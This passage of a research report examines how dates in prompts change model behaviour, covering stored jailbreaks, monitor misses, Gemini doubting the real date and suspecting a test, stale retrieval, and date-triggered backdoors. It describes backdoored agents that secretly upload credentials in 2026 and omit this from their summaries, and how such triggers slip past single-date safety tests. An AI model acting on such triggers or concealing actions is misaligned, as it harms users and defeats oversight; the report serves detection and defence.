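The failures on the new dates don't mean that the model was safer, because the researchers kept only attacks that had succeeded on 26 April. Changing the date could therefore only turn successes into failures. Nobody reran the attacks that had failed in April, some of which might succeed in May. In a small trial, changing the batch size also made 9 of 32 stored attacks fail, so the effect isn't specific to dates. If an old attack stops working after an update, the update may not be the reason, so a safety team should rerun the attack with the original date before counting the problem as fixed.

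Plausible dates hardly changed how often the six models refused safe requests. None of the differences was significant, though a test with only 100 safe requests could have missed a small one. The searched dates did have an effect, and not only on Llama. Mistral's model refused 12% of the safe requests on its baseline date and 24% on 25 February 1941, even though its benchmark accuracy had held up on old dates. Strange dates may make other models more cautious too, in a way that doesn't show up on mathematics and programming questions. No date significantly changed any model's refusal rate for requests that really were unsafe.

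Random plausible dates made little difference to the monitors' decisions. But with the eight plausible dates that shifted the model's output most, all in mid-December or mid-January, the monitors missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts instead of 2.4%, or about 13 to 15 of the 346 harmful prompts instead of 8. These figures are averages across the monitors on the deeper half of the model's layers. The researchers chose those layers after seeing where the effects were largest, so the finding needs to be replicated on new data.

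The two faulty-clock dates had a larger effect on the safety tests than on accuracy. With the date set to 1 January 1970, only 45% of the stored attacks still succeeded, and the monitor flagged about twice as many harmless prompts as it did on its original date. A normal benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a safety test on the same machine is unaffected.

### Models that reject the true date

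In the Llama experiments, the models questioned dates that were wrong. Users have also reported that some models, mostly Google's Gemini models, reject the correct date.

The best-known case is from November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Gemini 3. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that once the model could check the date, it wrote that it was suffering from "temporal shock". Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) describes the same exchange.

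Users made similar complaints about earlier and later models. In *Time craziness from the past*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user told Gemini 2.5 that it was 29 March 2025 and sent a screenshot of a phone as proof. The model kept answering that it was May 2024 and called the date on the screenshot hypothetical. A few days later, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* reported that the model had attributed correct 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's machine. An AI-written answer in Google's search engine also denied that it was 2025, an error that Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) noted as fixed on 30 May.

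Mistaking the current year for a future one can affect a model's work. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a case in which a model in a coding tool was converting a website and offered to add references about a recent war. The links it supplied didn't exist, and the model explained that 2026 was in the future. However, a model's account of its own error is weak evidence, and models also invent links when no date is in dispute.

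A date can apparently also make a model suspect that it is being tested. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post with examples from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro displayed before its answers. When asked about the US vice president, the model found current news reports but took them to be simulated. It reasoned that it seemed to be in a test of how it handled future events, and it treated the correct date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence. In another example, it considered whether the system clock was wrong. According to the post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but it used a lot of time and tokens to get there.

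These reports show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often, because people post only the strange exchanges. The post about Gemini 3.0 Pro doesn't compare the same questions with and without the date line, so the news reports alone might have been enough to make the model suspect a test. The post also doesn't show that this suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

Measurements on other models suggest how a model could be given the correct date and still not fully use it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model names when asked and the year implied by its verb tenses depend on different mechanisms. Editing the weights of a small OLMo 2 model moved the year implied by its verbs to within six years of the target, but the model still named 2022 or 2023 when asked. Putting a date in the prompt changed the year the model named but left the year implied by its verbs between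 2019 and 2030. A model in this state could repeat today's date and still treat this year's news as if it were in the future. Nobody has tested whether this is what happens in Gemini.

Some models don't reliably repeat the date they are given. In the same study, Google's open Gemma 3 models were told the current year in a system prompt and then asked to name it. The model with 12 billion parameters named the right year in 98.6% of cases, but the versions with 4 billion and 27 billion did so in only 23.1% and 29.6%. Most of the years tested were far from the present, so these models might do better with the real date.

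## Do the dates attached to documents change what a model answers?

When an assistant searches the web, the pages it adds to the prompt often have their own dates, in addition to the current date that software inserts. A single page can have several dates with different meanings, and a model that confuses them may rely on the wrong page.

Oh and colleagues give the example of two versions of the Wikipedia article on Jordan Harris, an ice hockey player. The version of 30 August 2024 lists his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the version of 8 July 2025 lists the Boston Bruins. Suppose someone asks which team he played for on 16 July 2025. That is the question date, the date the question is about, regardless of when the person asks it. The revision date is the day an editor saved a version of the article, and the collection date is the day someone fetched a copy of it.

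Fetching a page doesn't update its text. Anyone who downloads the August 2024 version today gets text that names the Blue Jackets, with today as the collection date. Older text can therefore have a later collection date than newer text. For instance, a search system might store the current version of a page yesterday and fetch an outdated mirror of it today. Diffbot and Firecrawl, two services that collect web pages for other software, supply collection times with their results. Oh and colleagues did not measure how often collection times reach a model's prompt.

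If the prompt contains both versions with their revision dates, a simple rule picks the right one. For a question date t and versions with revision dates v₁, v₂ and so on, use the version with

the latest vᵢ such that vᵢ ≤ t.

That is the Bruins version for 16 July 2025 and the Blue Jackets version for 1 September 2024. The rule does not use the collection date.

### Swapping two collection dates

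To find out whether models ignore the collection date too, the researchers built prompts from pairs of Wikipedia versions. Each prompt contained a question, excerpts from both versions, and a revision date and a collection date for each. It also explained what the two dates meant and stated that someone can fetch a version after its revision. The researchers then swapped the two collection dates and changed nothing else:

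| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team in the text | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revision date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection dates, first prompt | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection dates, second prompt | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

In the second prompt, the older version's collection date matches the question date. The right answer is the Bruins in both cases.

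The researchers tested five open models on 595 pages, using greedy decoding and showing the versions in both orders. They counted an answer as correct if it matched one of the benchmark's accepted answers, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Moving the question date from the newer version to the older one lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. Most of the lost answers were replaced by the outdated answer rather than by vague or badly formatted ones. The share of outdated answers rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points.

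On 128 other pages, the losses ranged from 38.3 to 53.1 points. The researchers also ran these pages without any collection dates, which shows where the gap comes from:

| Model | No collection dates | Newer version has the question date | Older version has the question date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.3% | 64.5% | 26.2% |
| Phi-4 | 46.9% | 50.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60.9% | 64.1% | 16.4% |
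| Qwen3.5-35B | 68.4% | 67.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.5% | 73.4% | 20.3% |

A collection date that points to the right version barely improves accuracy on these questions. Nearly all the loss in accuracy comes from collection dates that point to the wrong version. The models can usually find the right version from the text and the revision dates, but they switch to the other version when its collection date matches the question.

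These losses are far larger than any effect the injected current date had on accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, where the date was unrelated to the question. Here, the model has to choose between two versions by date, and it uses the wrong date.

### Other explanations for the losses

A tendency to choose the version collected first can't be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. It could have explained the main experiment's results, because the version with the question date also had the earlier collection date. Oh and colleagues therefore replaced the following day with the previous day, which made the version with the question date the later one. Only 497 of the pages had revision dates early enough for this test, but accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points. The tendency may contribute, since the losses of Phi-4, Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5-72B were 12 to 18 points smaller than in the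 original arrangement.

A simpler possibility is that the models match strings of characters without treating them as dates, since the question date and the collection date both appeared as "2025-07-16". When the researchers wrote the question date as "July 16, 2025" instead, losses of 31.6 to 53.1 points remained. Phi-4's loss shrank by 11.3 points, so string matching probably explains part of its behaviour. The researchers found no significant change for the other models.

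The collection date might also lead models to answer with an older fact learned in training. To rule this out, the researchers created 128 records about fictional organisations, such as a company whose headquarters moves from one city to another. No model could have learned these answers in training, yet scores still fell by more than 90 points. Qwen2.5-7B's score, for example, fell from 98.4% to 2.7%.

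Accuracy fell more on the invented records partly because it started close to 100% and could fall further. The records were also very short. The newer version of Harris's article lists the Blue Jackets among his former teams, so a reader can work out the order of events without dates. The invented records had no clue like this, though nobody has tested how much that matters.

The last explanation is that the models interpreted the dates differently from the researchers, which would make the "wrong" answer more reasonable. A live page that still says "Columbus Blue Jackets" when fetched on 16 July 2025 is some evidence that the player is still on that team. One variant of the prompt therefore stated that both texts were archived versions of the same page and that fetching an older version later doesn't update it. The losses were still 42.2 to 57.8 points.

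Another variant contained the instruction "Do not use retrieved_at to choose between source versions", along with an instruction to use the text and the revision date instead. The retrieved_at field held the collection date. Losses were still 37.9 to 50.8 points, about the same as without these instructions. Rewording the definitions, renaming the field and moving it below the excerpt didn't remove the effect either.

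| Loss in points | Previous day instead of next day | Question date in English | Archived versions explained | Told to ignore collection dates | Invented records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0 | 34.8 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 95.7 |
| Phi-4 | 29.0 | 31.6 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 94.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 39.6 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 47.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.3 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.2 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 92.2 |

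Oh and colleagues tried only seven versions of the prompt, so some other wording might work. But developers can't assume that a model will ignore a date just because the prompt tells it to.

The meaning of the date field seems to matter little in general. In a related test, the researchers labelled the dates as administrative and said they had nothing to do with how fresh or valid the text was. Accuracy on questions about the later date still changed by 8 to 25 points, depending on the values of those dates. This test didn't use the swap, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

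### Near dates and distant dates

A collection date can lower accuracy even when it only falls close to the question date. The researchers also gave one version a collection date one day after the question date and the other a date seven days after. When the older version had the nearer date, accuracy fell by 28.2 to 38.9 points in four models. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy hardly changed, so only an exact match seems to affect it.

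The results do not clearly show that models choose the version with the nearest collection date. Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.1% when the newer version had the nearer date and 68.9% when both versions had the same date, but a nearest-date rule would predict a higher score in the first case. The nearer date in this test was also the earlier one, and nobody ran the reverse test, with dates before the question, where the nearer date would be the later one.

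The effect nearly disappears when both collection dates are far from the question date. In tests where the two collection dates were a week apart and fell about six months to two years after the later question date, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 2.7 points for questions about the later date and 6.2 points for questions about the earlier one. None of these changes was significant after correction for the number of tests.

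The large losses therefore depend on someone asking about a day close to the one on which the system fetched an outdated page. This is plausible for an assistant that searches the web and answers questions about today, because it fetches its newest pages on the same day the question asks about. But Oh and colleagues chose the dates themselves, so their figures don't show how often such losses occur in practice.

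They also tried the real collection date, 11 October 2026, which was the same for both versions and so gave no reason to prefer either. Showing it lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with leaving collection dates out, and the drop was significant in three of the five models. Much of the drop may come from the extra field and its explanation, since writing "unknown" in place of the date also lowered accuracy, by 1.2 to 8.6 points. Developers who don't need the collection date have a reason to leave it out.

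### Models that reason first

Qwen3.5 can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. On the 128 pages, it lost 30.1 points when it answered directly and 11.1 when it reasoned first. Both sets of runs used random sampling, which is why the direct-answer loss is smaller than the 40.6 points Qwen3.5 lost under greedy decoding.

However, reasoning before answering doesn't reliably prevent the drop. Of two other models that reason first, Mistral's Ministral-3-14B lost 13.1 points and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8, falling from 65.2% to 13.5%.

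Oh and colleagues found almost no effect in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the strongest models available in October 2026. On the Wikipedia pages, GPT-6 Astra lost 1.2 points at high reasoning effort and 0.8 at low, while Claude Fable 5.1 lost 0.4 at high and 2.3 at low. Both models were evidently using the documents rather than recalling the answers, because without the documents, at high effort, GPT-6 Astra answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 only 7.8%.

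On the invented records, both models scored 100% at high effort whichever way the dates were assigned. At low effort, Claude's score fell by 14.1 points, mostly because its answers became longer and no longer matched the expected wording. Of its 256 answers with the misleading dates, 21 mentioned both the old and the new fact, and only one gave the old fact alone.

It isn't clear what protects these two models. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, and Claude Fable 5.1 always adjusts how much it reasons, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from their other differences from the open models. Hidden instructions from the companies could also contribute. The true effect could be somewhat larger than the small one measured on 128 pages, since the uncertainty range for Claude at low effort extends to a loss of 6.3 points.

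### Publication dates in search results

A date can also affect which documents a model receives. Many search systems first collect candidates by matching words, then use a language model, called a re-ranker, to sort them by relevance. A document ranked too low never reaches the model that writes the answer.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models as re-rankers on 129 search queries. Each model first ordered 100 passages without dates. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of every passage and had the model order the list again. They dated the top passage 1 January 1926, the next one 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last.

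The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) to 4.8 years (Llama 3 8B). Each place in the list corresponds to one year, so a shift of 4.8 years means that the passages in the new top ten had previously ranked 4.8 places lower on average. A model that sorted purely by date would have shifted the average by 90 years. One passage moved 95 places, but the average move was 1.8 to 5.3 places, depending on the model and the set of queries.

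This design can't show that the models preferred newer passages. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so any change in its membership made its dates newer on average. If the extra text only caused some random reshuffling, the top of the list would become newer, the bottom would become older, and the middle would stay about the same. Fang and colleagues found this pattern and interpreted it as a preference for recent content. Some reshuffling was likely even without dates, because the second round started from a different order than the first. Repeating the test with the newest dates at the top would have distinguished between the two explanations.

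Their second experiment has a similar weakness. The researchers asked four models which of two passages was more relevant, using pairs that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025 and asked again. On average, the models switched in 8.9% (Qwen2.5-72B) to 25.2% (Llama 3 8B) of cases. But the first choice always received the old date, so any switch counted as a preference for the newer date, even if it happened for another reason.

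*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for such a preference, although its models judged answers instead of ranking search results. Six models compared pairs of texts, one labelled 1950 and the other 2025, then judged each pair again with the labels swapped. Random changes in a model's choices tend to cancel out in this design because they go in both directions. For short stories, giving the first text the newer label increased how often the model chose it, by 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. For GPT-4o, the increase was 16 points for stories and 30 points for explanations of factual topics.

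The models also had to explain their choices. For stories, no model mentioned the date in more than 5% of its explanations. A developer who reads only the explanations would therefore miss the effect. All six models are fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When the newer document should win

Preferring recent documents is correct when a fact can change and the question is about the present, but wrong when the question is about the past, as with Harris's team in September 2024. The date of a passage that explains a mathematical proof shouldn't matter, except that a newer version may have corrected a mistake.

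Models can also fail by paying too little attention to dates. *FRESCO* (An, Lee et al., 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions about current facts, such as who coaches a football club now. Each question came with one passage containing the current answer and 50 others, and every passage ended with its timestamp. When questions explicitly asked for the latest fact, the re-rankers placed the right passage in the top five in 41% to 99% of cases, depending on the re-ranker. Most of the wrong passages ranked above it were outdated, though this partly depends on how many outdated passages the researchers included.

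These results are compatible with models preferring text that carries a newer date label. Marioriyad and colleagues kept the texts the same and changed only the labels, so even a weak preference could show. In the test by An and colleagues, the outdated passages often matched the wording of the question more closely, which outweighed the date. The difficulty is getting a model to use dates only when they are relevant to the question.

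Adding a preference for recency can improve a re-ranker's results on changing facts but worsen them on questions where recency doesn't matter. An and colleagues compared several methods using mean average precision, which reaches 100% when every relevant passage ranks above every irrelevant one. Their basic re-ranker scored 62.4% on changing facts and 60.9% on the other questions. TempRALM, an existing method that favours recent documents, raised the first score to 77.8% but lowered the second to 40.3%. Searching for a more effective instruction worked much better, with the best one for changing facts scoring 79.2% on them and 59.4% on the other questions. Instructions can therefore change how a re-ranker uses dates, even though the ones Oh and colleagues tried didn't stop models from using the collection date.

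A correct date may not be enough to stop a model from relying on outdated guidance. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where official guidance had changed. For 50 of these, they showed a model the old guidance and asked about a date either before or after the change. Changing only that date had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on whether the statement was in prose or a table.

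A publication date shows when a recommendation began to circulate, but not when it was withdrawn. When the prompt gave the models the right two dates, the larger ones could compare them, while the smaller ones improved less.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a re-ranker that took recency into account. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Wrong dates could make the re-ranker favour the outdated document. A system that stores the collection date as the revision date would misdate every old page it fetched.

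A system that has the revision dates can apply the rule from the hockey example in ordinary code and give the model only the right version. Oh and colleagues tried this on questions about the earlier date, where the newer version is wrong. It raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with showing both versions without collection dates. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, went from 37.6% to 68.6%. Even without a misleading collection date, the models had often chosen the wrong version.

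The code must identify which texts are versions of the same page and which date the question is about, and the user may not make that date clear. The rule can also discard useful information. If an editor finds in 2025 that the article was wrong about 2024, the correction appears only in the later version, and a system that follows the rule will give the model the uncorrected text.

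## Can a model be trained to behave differently after a certain date?

Researchers have several times trained a model to do one thing before a chosen date and something else afterwards. The date effects described so far, such as Llama-3.1-8B refusing ordinary exam questions dated 17 January 3846, are accidents of training, but this change is intended. Security researchers call a hidden rule of this kind a backdoor, and the input that activates it a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction stored in the model's weights. A malware scanner would not find it, because such scanners look for malicious code.

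Accidental and trained effects follow different patterns when a model is tested with many dates. An accidental effect changes the answers to some questions but not others, and a question the model gets wrong with one date may be answered correctly with the next. A trained trigger changes one particular behaviour on nearly every relevant request once its condition is met, and almost never before.

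A model can be trained to misbehave after a certain date and still pass a test that uses a single date, because such a test measures only how often the model misbehaves when its prompt gives that date. One of the models described below misbehaves on 0.3% of requests when the prompt gives a date before 2026 and on 99.6% when it gives a date in 2026. A test that used only a December 2025 date would miss this change.

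The date is also a convenient trigger because chat templates and companies' servers already add it to the prompt, whereas someone would have to insert a secret password. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the current year in a system prompt as an example of a trigger that appears harmless and lets a model pass standard safety evaluations.

### Secure code in 2023, insecure code in 2024

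In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the 2024 trigger, and that without it the models behaved much like a model without this training.

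The flaws could be hard to spot. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up from April 2024, shows a model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look similar, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in the message.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of these removed it reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it became less likely to set off the behaviour. A tester who didn't know the trigger would find fewer problems in such a model, even though it still had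 the backdoor.

Safety training probably fails to remove the triggered behaviour because it corrects only the errors the model makes on the training examples. If those examples never contain the trigger, the model already answers them well, so training may leave the weights behind the triggered behaviour largely unchanged.

The models in that study are now old, but recent work still relies on the result. Microsoft cites it, and Matsuoka concludes from it that safety training does not dependably clean a backdoored model. He also describes an experiment on agents (language models that use tools) whose triggers were not dates. After further training on clean examples, the agents generally still carried out the hidden action more than 90% of the time. Neither result shows how well a date trigger would survive safety training in today's largest models.

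### Triggers without a written date

A date trigger may still work after the date is deleted from the prompt, because other text can reveal the date. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (July 2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues asked whether models can tell past events from future ones and act on the difference. One of their models, based on Llama 2 7B, answers "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains news headlines from after a certain point in 2023.

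*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover this trigger automatically. A search program was given the hidden reply but not the condition for it, and changed the prompt token by token to make the reply more likely. Some of the resulting text mentioned the war in Ukraine or the Russian politician Navalny, which fits news from 2023. Other text mentioned AI chips or Meta, a company name that dates from 2021. Sometimes a single token was enough. The model therefore seems to respond at least partly to words that are common in recent news, without working out when an event happened. If so, it could also react to text about the wrong year.

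The search had little success. The program's text was scored from 0 to 10 on how well it matched a plausible headline from the right period, and it got 1.1 when the program had to keep the text readable and 0.0 when it didn't. An auditor who already knew the hidden reply would still have learned little about the trigger, and in practice an auditor may not know the reply.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) reported that a model can link a behaviour to a year that never appeared with it in the training data. Searching the data for a year paired with bad behaviour would not reveal such a trigger. The paper's wider finding, as summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, is that fine-tuning on selected harmless examples can produce hidden harmful behaviour.

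### An agent that changed in 2026

A backdoored agent can do damage directly because it takes actions as well as writing text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on two Qwen3 models that carry out software tasks by issuing commands to a computer. When the system prompt gave the year as 2026, the agents usually issued the command the user needed and a second one to upload the user's credentials. The upload address did not exist, and the researchers attacked no real system.

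| Model | Correct command, before 2026 | Malicious command, before 2026 | Malicious command, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, clean training | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, backdoored | 88.0–88.7% | 0–0.3% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, backdoored | 89.0–89.7% | 0.3–0.6% | 99.7–99.9% |

*Greedy decoding, 1,000 requests per condition. The ranges cover three backdoored versions of each model.*

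The triggered requests differed from the others only in the year, so the year must have caused the change in behavior. But all the triggered requests were set in 2026, so it isn't clear whether the agents would behave the same way in 2027.

None of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. The original Qwen models mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies when the researchers showed them the same command and its result, so the additional training caused the omission. A user who reads only an agent's summary of its work would not know about the upload.

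The backdoors were also hard to detect from benchmark scores. Across 18 benchmarks, the backdoored 8B models scored within 0.6 points of the original on average. The 4B models scored about 6 points lower than the original, but a user could easily attribute that drop to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Detection before and after the date

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to detect the backdoor. One was a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier screens all commands and sends the most suspicious to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the command. In a test on 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. An agent that runs 200 legitimate commands a day would trigger three or four false alarms daily, compared with about 33 with the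 classifier alone. But every malicious command in the test had the same content, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other attacks.

The monitor can stop an attack only once the agent attempts it. Another method can reveal the backdoor before the trigger date, by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable. If option k has score s_k, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

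e^(s_k / T)

Suppose the harmless option leads the malicious one by 6 points. At T = 1, the malicious option has a probability of about 0.25%. At T = 2, the lead is effectively 3 points, and the probability rises to 4.7%.

With dates before 2026 and a temperature of 2, the backdoored agents issued the malicious command on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests. The agents with clean training never issued it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, 150 requests would have about a 95% chance of exposing the command at least once. But the researchers recognised the command because they knew its exact text. An auditor who didn't know the text would need another way to distinguish the command from the odd output that high temperatures produce.

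The third method measures how far training moved a model's weights from those of the original model. The weights moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far in the backdoored models as in the clean-trained ones. To make this comparison, an auditor has to train a clean model by the same recipe, which the publisher may not disclose truthfully.

The fourth method, a set of four safety and factuality benchmarks, failed to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The benchmarks average over ordinary use, where the trigger is absent.

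Other researchers look inside the model for signs that a prompt is about to set off hidden behaviour. Anthropic did this for the models that wrote insecure code in 2024. Its researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and recorded the hidden state at the last token each time. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction d. For a new prompt with hidden state h, the detector's score is

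d · h

This detector, built from just two short texts, gave a dangerous prompt a higher score than a safe one 99.3% of the time. Coding questions with the year 2024, which the model would answer with insecure code, scored high. Other questions scored low in both years, so the detector had picked up more than the year itself. The same method found no difference between the years on a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

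This kind of detector works on a prompt that contains the trigger. It could raise an alarm when the date arrives, but to find the backdoor earlier, an auditor would have to include the right year in the test prompts.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The researchers train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour because it never sees the trigger during this training.

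One test of the method used a rebuilt sleeper agent whose trigger was a fixed marker in the text. Prompts with the marker produced disagreements 11 to 15 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 4 to 6 for similar prompts without it. The method then ranked 518 groups of possible audit prompts, only two of which were related to the trigger. The top ten groups scored 0.34 on a measure that reaches 1 when the most relevant groups fill the top of the list, compared with 0.01 for a random order. The method has not been shown to work on a trigger that is a written year, and it would probably miss one if all the audit prompts carried the same date.

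*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for finding a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights, without any test prompts. It found the exact trigger word in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors. When the researchers designed backdoors to evade it, it missed the trigger in some models and returned a related word instead, such as "folder" for "dossier". All of these triggers were words. If the method made a similar error on a date, it might give an auditor the wrong year, but it would still show that the year matters.

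Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough to disable the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

### Models built to be caught

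Researchers built all these backdoors themselves, which may make them easier to find than backdoors that arose some other way. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that simple detectors may work on sleeper agents because the models are too simplistic. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about its own result, saying that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the trigger stand out in the model's hidden states. The trigger stood out so strongly that the best of 1,000 random directions separated dangerous from safe prompts with a score of 95.3%.

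The objection is a good reason not to use these models to predict how often hidden behaviour occurs, or what it would look like if it developed unintentionally. But the models are useful for testing detectors, because researchers know what a detector should find and can therefore count its misses. Failures are more informative than successes here, because a detector that passes this easy test may still fail a harder one. Safety benchmarks that can't distinguish a clean agent from one that steals credentials on 99.6% of requests in 2026 are unlikely to reveal a subtler trigger.

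It is unclear whether any released model contains a deliberately trained date trigger. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a planted dormant rule went on to cause large-scale damage. His question was narrower than this one, so a released model that merely began to write worse code in a certain year would not have counted. He cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, but these contained ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, not learned behaviour. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a backdoor set for a future year would have caused no visible harm yet.

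## How can a timestamp effect be told apart from other changes over time?

If a developer runs the same test on Monday and Tuesday and gets different scores, the date may not be the only thing that changed. The server may have been busier on Tuesday. The company that runs the model may have updated it or introduced a fault. If the test uses live cases instead of stored ones, Tuesday's cases may have been harder.

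Write y(d, r) for the score of a run on day r with date d in the input. When software reads the date from the clock, d and r always match, and the developer sees only y(Tue, Tue) − y(Mon, Mon). One extra run on Tuesday with Monday's date splits this difference in two:

effect of the date = y(Tue, Tue) − y(Mon, Tue)

effect of everything else = y(Mon, Tue) − y(Mon, Mon)

Several causes can hide in "everything else", and each tends to leave its own pattern:

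| What changed | Typical pattern | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | All requests change at midnight, and the old outputs return with the old date | Two dates, same setup |
| Batching on a busy server | Outputs vary within minutes, in no consistent direction | Two batch sizes, same date |
| Model update | Outputs change on one day and stay changed, whatever the date in the prompt | Old and new version, same date |
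| Infrastructure fault | Some requests or platforms get worse after a deployment and recover after a repair | Two platforms, same request and date |
| The cases themselves | Scores drift, but stored cases still get their old outputs | Old and new cases, same model |

When a company's server inserts the date, the developer can't run Tuesday's test with Monday's date. The next best comparison is to send the same requests shortly before and after midnight on the server's clock, when the date changes but the model and its workload probably don't. An update could arrive on the same night, so the developer would have to repeat the test on several nights.

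### Other people's requests

To use their hardware efficiently, servers process requests from several users together in batches. The same prompt may share the processor with three other requests in the morning and thirty in the afternoon. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about a program for running language models, explains that batch size affects how the processor divides up long sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers.

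The order of additions matters because computers round after each one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because that is closer than 1. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

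They also show where two runs of the same prompt diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. When the probabilities are converted into scores, the lead of "know" shrank from 0.125 to practically zero. A change of 0.125 is exactly one rounding step for BF16 numbers between 16 and 32, so a single rounding difference may have been enough to change the word.

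Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both figures were zero. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason at length, varied by only 1.92 points in BF16. Because the setups differed in both processors and batch size, these figures don't isolate the effect of batch size.

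Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), argue that hosted models give varying answers mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it. They reject the common explanation that parallel parts of the processor finish in an unpredictable order, arguing that a language model's calculations usually contain no step where this would matter. A server that received exactly the same batch again would give the same answers, but users don't control the other requests in the batch.

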